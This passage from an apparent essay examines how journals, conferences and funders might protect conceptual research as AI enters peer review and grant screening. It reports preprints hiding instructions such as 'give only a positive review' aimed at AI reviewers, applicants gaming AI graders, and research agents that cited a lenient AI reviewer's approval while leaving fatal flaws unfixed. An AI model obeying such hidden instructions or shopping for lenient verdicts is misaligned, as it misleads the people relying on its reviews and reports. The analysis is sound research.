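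Under an older rule on Annals of Mathematics' *Editorial Board* page, the editors will consider computer-assisted proofs of "exceptionally important" theorems. Referees check the human part of the proof "in the traditional manner"; this part reduces the problem to one a computer can handle. They don't have to check the computer part line by line, but they look at how the authors guarded against error. London Mathematical Society's *Computer Aided Proofs* sets no higher bar of importance for such papers and requires only well-documented code that an interested person can inspect.

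*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, reads the Annals statement as requiring people to referee all 166 pages of the company's paper, regardless of what Lean has certified. That is a reasonable reading for a paper with a written argument. But the editors wrote their statement for proofs such as Hales's, in which people did the reasoning and computers did long calculations. Alpöge's 17 million lines contain no separate human part to referee. The editors will have to decide whether to require a written account before considering such a proof. Requiring one would be the strongest protection for understanding that any leading journal offers.

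Lehalle suggests that authors state their intension in the written account, then break the argument into lemmas and mark the weak and strong links. If a theorem holds only for smooth surfaces because one lemma fails at corners, that lemma is a weak link, and marking it shows other people where to work. A strong link is a technique the author expects to be useful elsewhere. Referees would concentrate on whether the weak links could easily be improved. Lehalle worries that without this, someone could ask an AI system for any valid proof of a theorem and get the weakest possible one, made only of weak links, and nobody would know. His proposal is a work in progress, and he says he is not an expert in the branches of logic he uses to define its terms. Editors could adopt the plain-language version without the formal definitions.

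A simpler proposal, from the University of Bath mathematician Kit Yates in Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, is that journals should require authors to explain what is new, why it matters and what AI did. He imagines an AI system that proves that the square of any number divisible by 2 is divisible by 4, then that the square of any number divisible by 3 is divisible by 9, and so on forever. Every proof is correct, though together they contain only one idea. His rule would catch this case, but authors can have a language model write a plausible explanation of why their work matters, so referees would have to check that explanation. Mathematical Discourse, a new peer-reviewed journal of recorded research talks that Tao cites in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), judges people partly on whether they can explain a result aloud, which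 is harder to delegate.

Limits on submissions are the bluntest response. Lehalle reports that several journals have stopped evaluating new manuscripts, though he cites only one, *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics*, which in October announced measures against rising submissions. A complete halt hurts careful authors as much as careless ones. A cap of, say, two papers per author per year would mainly hurt people who produce papers quickly, since hardly anyone writes two good conceptual papers a year. The cap would work only if editors could stop people from submitting under a friend's name. Pingali, the mathematician at the Indian Institute of Science, warned that "the journal economy will collapse" if a model as good as a Fields medallist becomes available for $100 a month, according to the Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

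### Fashion and reputation

The founders of PLOS ONE had a real grievance. Referees judging importance can be swayed by who wrote a paper, and there is good experimental evidence that they are. In *Nobel and novice*, Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers the same finance paper, written by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and a little-known junior colleague, but varied which author's name they saw. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the junior author's name.

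Editors and referees who judge significance also miss the most important work. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero, 2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The journals chose well on average, as the papers they rejected later received fewer citations than those they accepted. But they rejected all 14 of the most-cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to referees. Experts are apparently better at recognising solid work than exceptional work, and protections for conceptual research are largely meant for exceptional work.

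Removing significance from the decision would not remove the bias, because reputation also affects judgements of soundness. In 1982 the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took 12 published articles by people at prestigious departments and resubmitted them, under invented names and institutions, to the journals that had printed them. Three journals noticed. Eight of the other nine rejected the article, and the referees mostly cited serious flaws in method. The study had no comparison group, and these journals rejected most of what they received, so some of the rejections may only show how inconsistent referees are. A proof checker's result does not depend on who the author is. That is an argument for automating the judgement of soundness wherever a program can do it, and putting the effort into making the judgement of significance fairer.

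If journals stop judging significance, hiring committees and funders will judge it instead. They see the candidate's name and university, and often have less time and knowledge than a referee. Authors' move from *PLOS ONE* to *Scientific Reports* suggests that people fall back on the publisher's reputation. A referee's written reasons, which *eLife* publishes, are at least open to challenge. A journal could also ask new experts to grade the same papers after five years and publish both sets of grades, which would show how often the first judges had followed fashion.

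Hiding authors' names from referees is easier, and the experiment with Smith's paper suggests that it would help unknown authors. It works poorly where everyone posts a preprint first, since a referee can find the author by searching for the title. It also doesn't counter fashion in subjects, because a referee who thinks a topic is dead will still reject an anonymous paper on it.

Editors can do more to counter fashion by changing how they combine referees' opinions. Suppose each of three referees has a 30% chance of seeing the merit in a good but unfamiliar idea, and a 5% chance of being impressed by a bad one. If the editor requires two referees in favour, a good paper has about a 22% chance of acceptance and a bad one less than 1%. If one enthusiastic referee is enough, the good paper's chance rises to 66% and the bad one's to 14%. With 10 good unfamiliar papers among 200 submissions,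 requiring two referees would publish about 2 good papers and 1 bad one, while requiring one would publish 6 or 7 good papers and 27 bad ones. A journal that wants to catch unfashionable ideas might accept 27 bad papers. But with 2,000 submissions and the same 10 good papers, it would publish more than 280 bad papers to get the same 6 or 7 good ones.

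## AI as an assistant to expert judgement, not a scorer

Reserved grants, essay prizes, position tracks and careful journals all need informed people to read more than they have time for. An AI system can read a paper within minutes for about a dollar, so funders and conference chairs have begun to use one as an extra reader. Whether this helps hard-to-verify research depends on who makes the decision. The same model can be an assistant, giving comments that people may ignore, or a scorer, giving a grade that decides the outcome or ranks the papers. If its comments identify a case where a definition breaks down, a referee can look at the case and decide whether it matters. If it gives the paper 4 out of 10 and the editor rejects everything below 5, the paper is rejected without anyone having to examine it.

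### What a grade does to research

Conceptual research has no automatic check, which is part of the reason AI has not made it easy to produce. If AI grades counted in evaluation, they would become such a check, but an unreliable one, and authors would learn to satisfy it. Suppose a weak essay has a 5% chance of passing an AI grader each time it is reworded. If the attempts are independent, an author who can run the same model herself has a 64% chance of getting at least one version to pass within 20 attempts, and a 92% chance within 50. Her real chances would be lower, since a flaw that survives one rewording will often survive the next. But she could still test far more versions on a model than on a human referee, and *Just Ask the Model* notes that companies already sell automated referee reports to authors.

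AI developers could also train essay-writing systems on the grade. Those systems would then get higher grades, whether or not their ideas improved.

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) sorts the uses of AI in peer review by how much the AI does. AI can help authors before they submit, help reviewers write, contribute a review of its own, or run the whole process. The paper separates AI reviews that assess only objective matters, such as whether a proof holds, from those that add a rating. This is close to the line between assistant and scorer, but leaving out the rating does not always keep AI in the assistant's role. The paper also describes a hypothetical conference where AI writes every review and one person reads them and decides. That person may overrule the reviews, but with hundreds of papers to get through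 and no other opinion to consult, she will mostly follow them.

### Criticism before submission

AI criticism is safest when it goes to the author before anyone else has seen the paper. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) splits a complete manuscript into sections and uses more computing power on the harder ones. It checks each section in the context of the whole paper, then merges the results into one report, using web search to weed out references that don't exist. The author receives a summary, a list of possible mistakes and a list of small corrections.

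Jayaram and colleagues tested PAT on 26 papers in mathematics and computer science that contained 29 known errors in equations or proofs. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors, and PAT, using the same model, found 26. These figures leave out false alarms, which matter as much to a busy reader. The team points out that if a model raises 10 complaints each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of catching a critical error, a person must sift through about 100 complaints to find one that matters.

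In late 2025 the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered authors one report each from the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) before its deadline. Woodruff's *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* promised that the reports were optional and that the programme committee would not see them. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that more than 80% of papers opted in. Of 124 authors who answered a survey, 97% said they would use PAT again, and 11.6% said it had found a gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. But only 55.8% thought the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. These authors could tolerate many false complaints because they knew their own proofs, but a funder's programme officer reading about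 an unfamiliar subject could not tell which complaints were true.

ICML ran the same experiment in January 2026 on about 4,500 papers. Among respondents whose papers contained theory, 35.4% reported a substantial gap. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, the conference's account by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports that 73.3% of 869 respondents found the tool very or mostly helpful, while the later Google paper gives 90.7% of 733. Both surveys relied on volunteers and had no comparison group, so they are better evidence that authors like the tool than that it improves papers.

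Checking proofs is very different from judging concepts, but the same kind of criticism can sometimes overturn a paper's main claim. Mohnblatt (2026), in *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, describes a celebrated result by the cryptographers Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev, who believed they had built a sought-after type of very short proof from a standard assumption. A few days later, Guan announced a bug that neither of them could fix. Gemini had found it after human readers missed it. Guan and Yogev withdrew the main claim but salvaged other parts of the paper.

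An author of a conceptual paper can ask for something similar. If she defines deception as saying something false in order to mislead, an AI system may offer the case of a chatbot that misleads people with carefully chosen truths. She can easily see that her definition excludes this case. Whether it should include it depends on what the concept is for, which the AI's counterexamples won't settle. She also has to avoid adding an exception for every objection, since a definition with twenty exceptions is usually worse than one with a known weakness.

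Jayaram and colleagues point out that when AI removes the obvious mistakes from every paper, weak papers look stronger and reviewers have to work harder to find the good ones.

### Earlier work and maps of an argument

AI may help conceptual research most by searching for earlier work, because a person can check the results by reading them. A judge describes the idea and receives the closest earlier papers. A good search could give every judge the background that let Saad, a judge in the 2024 essay contest, recognise familiar ideas in one entry.

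A search can invent a paper, which is easy to discover, but it is harder to notice when it misses the paper that matters. The results also depend on where the search looks. The developers of an AI reviewer used at a conference described below told it to cite only work published at relevant venues. In AI alignment, that would exclude most of the forum posts where people such as Wentworth and Dai set out their ideas.

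An argument map helps readers find out what a long argument depends on. In Ma's proposed blueprints, the author puts each claim and each thing it depends on in a separate box and labels the arrows between them, for example "supports" or "contradicts". Suppose an author claims that no benchmark can show that a model is honest. She has three premises: a benchmark can only ask questions whose answers its makers know, the worry concerns questions whose answers nobody knows, and a model might be honest only when people can check. None of these supports the claim alone, so she joins them in a box that Ma calls a synthesis. A reviewer who doubts the third premise attaches a "risk" to it, and the author has to answer it or mark her claim as less certain.

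People and AI agents can edit the same map, so an agent could draft one from a finished paper or search for risks that the author missed. The software runs about a dozen automatic checks, including one that warns when an author has marked a claim as supported but nothing in the map supports it. Ma designed the checks to warn but never block a paper, because they can detect a missing arrow but not a bad argument.

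An author can still hide the difficult step inside one long synthesis, and AI can generate a plausible map as easily as plausible prose. Ma has not yet tested whether maps save reviewers time. A map also shows what depends on a definition but not whether the definition is good, and in conceptual work the definition is often the main contribution.

### Comments to reviewers

The best experiment on AI assistance took place at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checked reviews for vague criticism, questions that the submission already answered, and unprofessional remarks. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system read it alongside the submission, without seeing the reviewer's scores, and posted any suggestions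 where only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see them. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system replied that the submission already gave results for one version, and the reviewer asked about a newer one instead.

The team divided 11,553 papers at random into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews could receive suggestions. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the system posted nothing when a review was already good or when its own suggestions failed a quality test. But even if none of those reviewers made changes, the revision rate among everyone selected would be 22%, still 13 percentage points above the control group. Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals,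 without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. That sample included only reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions.

The AI's suggestions to reviewers had no clear effect on acceptance decisions. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. This is a good result for an assistant, because the reviews became more specific while people still made the decisions. Such an assistant might also help papers with unfamiliar ideas. Authors often complain that reviewers call a paper "not novel" without explaining why, and a request for reasons makes that harder. But nearly half of the suggestions asked reviewers to clarify a point about methods, so papers with experiments probably benefited most. The reported results do not separate conceptual papers from others.

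In autumn 2025, the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence gave each of the 22,977 papers under full review in its main track one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI review contained no score or recommendation and did not replace a human reviewer. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system wrote all the AI reviews in less than a day for under $1 a paper, using computing credits donated by OpenAI.

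In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in spotting technical errors, but found them more likely to dwell on minor issues. The most frequent complaint in written comments about the pilot was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. The system also did worse on significance in a separate test, in which the team planted flaws in published papers. It caught 76% of the correctness flaws but only 45% of the significance flaws. The part of the system devoted to significance had caught 53%, so the system dropped some of its findings when compiling the final review.

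Of the committee members who answered, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of a paper. That is a lot of influence, because if the same share held for all reviewers and they reacted independently, the AI review would have changed at least one reviewer's view on about a quarter of papers with two human reviewers. Every paper received an AI review, so the pilot had no comparison group to show whether this affected acceptance.

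### When the grade counts

Grant-making has moved furthest towards scoring, partly because funders are short of time. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reported that applications to 12 funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025. Human scores are also a low standard to beat. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 4,000 social science proposals in which two reviewers' scores for the same proposal correlated at only about 0.2, where 1 means perfect agreement.

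The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona uses AI to predict which biomedical proposals will fail. Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a digest of a news report in *Nature*, gives the figures for one round. The system flagged 122 of 714 applications. Two people reinstated 46 of those (38%), and the foundation rejected the other 76 without specialist review. Specialists then reviewed the remaining 638 applications, of which 34 won funding.

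If the 76 rejected applications had been as good as the rest, about four of them would have won. The true number is probably lower, since both the system and two people had doubts about them, but nobody can know because no specialist reviewed them. Rejecting them early cut the specialists' workload by about 11%. According to *AI assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals*, the foundation has decided to screen applications this way systematically, while looking for ways to let rejected applicants seek redress. Science|Business reported that the foundation's own evaluators are sceptical.

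In a paper on the foundation's pilot, Carbonell Cortés, Rondelli and López-Verdeguer describe the targets as "immature" proposals. Immaturity may be a reasonable test in biomedicine, where a strong proposal usually has preliminary data and a worked-out plan. But a conceptual researcher who is still looking for the right question will also seem immature, and so might a project like Capecchi's.

Some funders use AI for tasks other than judging merit. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses machine learning to match proposals with reviewers and to analyse the reviews, according to the consultancy Technopolis Group. Technopolis adds that the decisive choices often concern proposals in the middle of the range, where an AI system that identifies hopeless cases is little help.

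Applicants can exploit a bias in an AI grader. *Scientific Text Analysis with Robots applied to observatory proposals* (Jerabkova, Boffin and colleagues, 2024) describes a European Southern Observatory trial in which ChatGPT graded proposals for telescope time. ChatGPT gave higher marks than people did and tended to favour proposals it had written. Today's models may not favour their own writing, but an applicant who suspected that the grader did could have the same model write the proposal.

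In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 preprints with instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only a positive review, hidden in white or tiny text. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Conferences can strip hidden text from a file, but they have no similar remedy for an ordinary-looking introduction that its author has tuned to score well with a model.

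Hidden instructions work only when reviewers have AI do their reviewing, and many do. Jayaram and colleagues cite an estimate by Pangram, whose detector NeurIPS used on position papers, that 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI, against the rules. A reviewer who copies an AI system's rating into the form is letting the AI score the paper without telling anyone.

### Training models on expert taste

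Supporters of AI scoring can reply that unreliable graders are a reason to build better ones. A developer could collect many expert judgements, train a model to predict them, and use its predictions as the training signal that conceptual research lacks. AI systems could then train to generate research ideas as they now train to write proofs.

Disagreement between experts is less of an obstacle than it seems. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation about prize juries, that a rating is the sum of true merit and a reviewer's random error. If two reviewers' ratings correlate at 0.2, then merit accounts for 20% of the variance, and one reviewer's rating correlates with merit at √0.2, or about 0.45. A model that learns from thousands of ratings can do better, because the random errors largely cancel out. Its correlation with merit is

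$$\rho_{\text{merit}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{rating}}}{\sqrt{r}}$$

where ρ_rating is its correlation with a new reviewer's ratings and r is the reliability of those ratings, here 0.2. A model that correlates with the new reviewer at 0.3, which sounds poor, correlates with merit at about 0.67. It would be a better judge than the people who trained it.

"Merit" in this calculation means whatever the reviewers have in common, including their prejudices. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) compares AI ratings with expert scores for Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold showed in 1997 that those experts had rated women well below equally productive men. A model that matched the experts perfectly would have made the same mistake. Reviewers can also share a dislike of unfamiliar ideas, and a model trained on their ratings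 would apply that dislike to every application.

The results so far are mixed. According to the same paper, language models are moderately good at estimating the quality of published articles. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a test on more than 200 past applications, in which AI was as good as generalist reviewers at identifying the ones the organisation had funded. The test cost about $200, compared with $3,000 for the usual process, but it gave the AI no credit for spotting a good proposal that people had turned down. The "la Caixa" system also learned from successful past applications, which makes it a working example of learned taste. The people who checked its negative verdicts rejected more than a third of them.

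Training a model on what later proved useful would avoid copying the reviewers' opinions. But it would be hard to test, because a language model's training data already includes the later literature. If it ranked Galois's manuscript above the other mathematics of 1830, it might only be recognising the name. A fair test would use new papers and wait ten years to see which proved useful.

### Agents with an open question

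If AI systems already had good research taste, their research should show it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* with two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. They gave an AI agent each paper's central question and asked the researchers who wrote each paper to grade the result. The agent couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for analysing tables differ from the data it expects.

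The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips for each question. It surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines. People helped only with logistics and, late on, asked for clearer writing. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agent's opening ideas were reasonable and close to their own early ones, but it dropped the most ambitious of them within ten hours, after small tests on handpicked or artificial data. On the personas question, it planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

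Anthropic's automated alignment researchers had a score after every attempt, and the contrast with this case suggests how much that helped them. Here the nearest equivalent was criticism from AI reviewers, which the agents used badly. Over fifteen rounds, their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. But it listed the fatal ones among many minor ones, and the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of rethinking the project. A more lenient outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. Rewriting alone never got the strict reviewer to recommend acceptance, so the 50 attempts in the earlier example may be optimistic, but finding a more lenient reviewer took no extra effort.

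Kirgis and colleagues think a reliable AI judge of research could bring quick progress, because developers could train agents against it. They cannot tell whether the reviewers in their experiment were reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

The experiment covered only two questions, and the graders knew AI had written the papers. The team discloses that some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, which could have affected the test's design. A run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to try some. For now, the experiment suggests dividing the work so that AI finds objections and people decide which ones matter.

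### How advice turns into a grade

Even when the rules say that people decide, people may stop doing so, most obviously because they are short of time. If applications rise by 57% and the number of readers stays the same, the time available for each proposal falls from an hour to 38 minutes. In India, programme officers already sort large numbers of proposals under severe time constraints, often by rules of thumb, according to *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026). An officer given a summary and a suggested ranking will be tempted to read only the proposals near the cut-off. Those at the bottom are then rejected on the AI's ranking alone, even though an official signs every rejection.

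The default outcome also matters. Nearly three quarters of the ICLR reviewers who received suggestions left their reviews essentially unchanged, which did no harm because their original reviews stood. At "la Caixa", a flagged application stays out unless someone reinstates it, so the same inaction would hurt the applicant. The foundation's two checkers were willing to overrule the system, but they had only 122 cases to consider.

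Even optional advice can standardise research. After the STOC and ICML experiments, NeurIPS and ICLR offered authors the same Google tool. Each author can reject any comment, but if thousands of them accept even a third of the comments from one source, their papers will drift in the same direction. Reviewers who consult a similar model will then be judging papers already revised to suit it. Jayaram and colleagues worry that AI reviewers could narrow the range of opinion. Using another company's model may not help much, because Bisht and colleagues found that models from different companies gave similar hypotheses.

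People also lose the skill they need to disagree with AI. Jeannot (2026) argues in *The Industrialization of Research* that if institutions train fewer researchers because AI is cheaper, they will eventually lack the expertise to correct it. The essay has no data, though some AAAI respondents feared the same decline in reviewing. Conceptual research would suffer early, because people can't learn to recognise a good question by reading a list of errors.

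Organisers can design against each of these pressures. The conferences that offer PAT keep its reports from reviewers and chairs, so no committee can rely on them. AAAI left scores out of its AI reviews, so readers had to weigh the reasons, but it did show the reviews to the people making decisions. ICLR's system commented only after the reviewer had finished a first draft. A conference could go further by having reviewers record their judgement of a paper's significance before they see any AI comments. That would keep their opinions independent, though they would sometimes learn of an objection late.

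A conference could test whether its AI assistant was in effect scoring papers by repeating ICLR's random assignment, with papers sorted beforehand into conceptual and checkable ones. If conceptual papers did worse only when reviewers saw AI comments, the comments would be affecting decisions. A funder could run a similar test by sending some flagged applications to specialists without telling them which ones were flagged. Auditing a tenth of 122 flagged applications would mean about 12 a year. With a success rate near 5%, those would yield less than one winner a year even if they were as good as the others. The funder would learn more from comparing the specialists' scores than from counting winners, and would still need to pool several years' results.

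## Which protections hold up under competition

A conference that makes reviewers judge a paper's significance before they see any AI comments will work more slowly than one that doesn't. A funder that gives ten-year grants will have less to show after three years than one that pays for benchmark scores. In both cases the institution puts itself at a disadvantage, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of the field. A protection can therefore work well and still disappear, because the institutions that adopt it become less competitive than those that don't.

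### Five institutions and a shared cost

Suppose five institutions, which could be universities, funders or AI companies, decide each year whether to spend 10 units of money on hard-to-verify research. Researchers publish their concepts and anyone can use them, so each 10 units spent bring a benefit of 4 to every one of the five, including the one that paid. If k institutions pay, the payoffs are

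$$\text{payer: } 4k - 10 \qquad\qquad \text{non-payer: } 4k$$

If all five institutions pay, each gains 10, and if none pay, none gain anything. But an institution that stops paying while the other four continue gains 16, and one that pays alone loses 6. Whatever the others do, each institution is 6 better off keeping its money. So all five keep it, and each misses the gain of 10. Economists call this a public goods problem.

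Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose each institution that keeps its 10 units spends them on quick, checkable results and takes 1 unit of business from every rival that paid for conceptual work. Keeping the money is then better by 10 units instead of 6, still regardless of what the others do.

Institutions deal with one another year after year, so they could agree to pay only as long as everyone else does. In the version without rivalry, an institution that secretly stops paying collects 16 a year until the others notice and stop too, after which nobody gets anything. If it values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's, cheating is worthwhile only if the others take ten years or more to notice. A company that expects somebody to win the AI race soon may value next year's payoff at only 60%, in which case a two-year delay is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

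Agreements among institutions to protect research spending are especially fragile for conceptual research, because a spending cut can take years to show in the results. Institutions that want to check that the others are complying would have to look at spending directly.

### Changing the payoffs

An endowment that can be spent only on this research removes the temptation to spend the money elsewhere, but it has to cover most of the cost. If a donor gives 5 of the 10 units, the institution still pays 5 for a return of 4 and will decline, so the donor must give more than 6. Ten conceptual researchers, at the $150 an hour used earlier, cost $3 million a year. At a 4% annual payout, funding them indefinitely would take a $75 million endowment. Even then, an institution already paying for ten such researchers could take the donation and withdraw its own money, leaving the field no better off.

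A binding rule works if the penalty for breaking it is more than 6. If an inspector catches only one offender in four, the penalty has to be more than 24. The rule must also cover enough institutions. If it binds three of the five, each of the three gains 2, while the two outsiders each gain 12 without contributing. If it binds only two, both lose. With rivalry included, three would only break even, so the rule would have to bind at least four.

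A change in buyers' preferences protects conceptual research if buyers will pay a premium of more than 6 for real conceptual work. The buyers could be hiring committees that value a good concept as highly as a good proof, or customers who prefer an AI system whose maker has studied how it might fail. But an institution that can pass off benchmark work as conceptual research can collect the premium and keep the quick results.

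These three remedies lead to four tests that apply to any protection:

- Who pays, and could they use the same money to compete?
- Does a rival gain by refusing to take part or by dropping out?
- Can somebody outside see whether the institution has kept its promise, and punish it if it hasn't?
- Can people relabel other work so that it qualifies?

### OpenAI's 20%

The best-documented promise of this kind came from OpenAI, which created a team called Superalignment in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute is processing power, mostly from specialised chips. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

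*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen unnamed people who said the team got far less than that. They said it received an ordinary share of the company's compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. The company did not respond to questions. Anonymous former colleagues may have had grievances, but Leike wrote publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed mainly about timing. Five said the problem grew worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while another said it had been there from the beginning.

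Nobody had defined how to count the 20%. One source said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year followed by the bulk at the end. On the last reading, OpenAI could have delivered 1% a year for three years and still claimed to be on schedule. The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its compute had since tripled, 20% of the earlier amount would have been less than 7% of the new total. And because OpenAI expected "many teams" to contribute, it could have counted work outside Superalignment towards the 20%.

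Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and the company told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. A protection that depends on one senior person ends when that person leaves or loses influence in the company.

OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its main research division to keep them from being isolated. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw merit in the move, though he granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who work beside the people building new models may see failures sooner. But once the team was gone, outsiders had no separate group whose size and resources they could ask about.

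Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also said they wanted much more testing of models under development and less reliance on theories about how to make future models safe. This was a move towards checkable work, but the original programme had already leaned that way. It planned to use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, and to train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its methods caught them. The episode is therefore better evidence about long-term research in a competitive company than about conceptual research, which needs people and time more than chips.

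In September 2024 OpenAI set up a mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam. Its job was to promote the company's stated aim that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity, so it did not replace the earlier team. In early 2026 the company disbanded this team too and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became chief futurist, but by August he and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had both left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning the most powerful models were undergoing a messy reorganisation.

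In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a unilateral pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The Future of Life Institute asked it to reverse the change in *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

OpenAI's promise fails all four tests. To keep it, the company would have had to give up chips it could otherwise use for products, while any rival that made no such promise could put all its chips into products. Nobody outside the company could measure whether it kept the promise. "Superintelligence alignment" was also broad enough to include a good deal of ordinary model development.

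### Telephone bills and open-ended research

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, did open-ended research for decades while AT&T was a regulated monopoly. Regulators let AT&T set prices that covered its costs plus a reasonable profit, and its local companies passed a small percentage of their revenue to the parent, partly to support research. Telephone subscribers paid for Bell Labs through their bills, and no competitor could draw them away by skipping the research and charging less.

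Bell Labs' best-known invention, the transistor of 1947, was easy to test. Claude Shannon's theory of information, published the following year, is a better example of conceptual work. Shannon defined the amount of information in a message and showed that any communication channel has a maximum rate at which people can send messages with almost no errors. He did not say how to build a practical system that reached this limit, and engineers only came close in the 1990s. An employer that judged his paper by the equipment that came out of it within five years would have thought little of it.

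In 1982 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to give up its local telephone companies, which it did in 1984. It kept Bell Labs but lost the steady fees from local service and had to compete for long-distance customers. Open-ended research continued at first. Steven Chu and his colleagues used lasers to cool atoms there in 1985, work that later won him a share of a Nobel Prize. In 1996 AT&T split off its equipment business as Lucent, which took most of Bell Labs. Lucent's sales collapsed a few years later, when telephone companies stopped buying equipment, and it merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. By 2008 *Nature* could find only four scientists at the laboratory still working on fundamental physics.

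Other causes may have contributed in the 24 years between the break-up and that count. The slump in telecommunications would have hurt any equipment maker, and other large American companies also cut their basic research in those decades. But the slump did so much damage because by then the laboratory depended on a company that could lose its customers.

The monopoly also had drawbacks for subscribers, who had no say in how much research they paid for. Long-distance calls became much cheaper once AT&T had competitors. AT&T had also never promised to do basic research. Its managers chose to, partly because they knew a famous laboratory made the monopoly easier to defend. Bell Labs passes the tests on payment and rivalry, and its managers were hard to fool with a label because they knew the researchers personally, but it would have failed the test on enforcement if those managers had changed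 their minds.

A government could copy the useful part without creating a monopoly by charging every AI company the same percentage of its revenue. If five companies each had revenue of $10 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $50 million a year, enough for about 165 researchers at $300,000 each. No company could gain an advantage by avoiding the levy unless it could move to a country without one. The government would still have to spend the money well, which raises the same difficulties as a public reserve.

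### What laboratories disclose

Outsiders can enforce a promise about research only if they know how a company divides its effort. Anthropic began publishing some figures on this in September 2026. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. For research that AI systems carried out themselves, the share was 12%. Anthropic calls both figures conservative because it classified compute as capability work when it served safety and capability equally.

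The company did not split the safety share into checkable and hard-to-verify work, and no other major laboratory appears to publish that split. Safety's higher share in research done by AI would make sense if agents were running scored safety experiments like those Chen and colleagues described, but the published figures don't show whether they were.

Compute is also a poor measure of conceptual work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes Anthropic's caveat that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on chips. Suppose a laboratory spends 5.9% of its compute on benchmark-driven safety experiments, and its 20 conceptual researchers use another 0.1%. If it dismissed all 20, its published safety share would fall from 6% to 5.9%, a drop nobody would notice. The loss would be obvious in a count of staff hours. The laboratory could sort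 projects with the rule suggested earlier for reserves, by asking whether a program could check that each one had succeeded.

Published papers can't reliably show how much of a company's research is safety work. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tried to estimate each company's safety share from its publications, and a reader objected that laboratories rarely publish research that improves their leading models. If a company publishes most of its safety work but little of its other work, its papers will greatly overstate its safety share.

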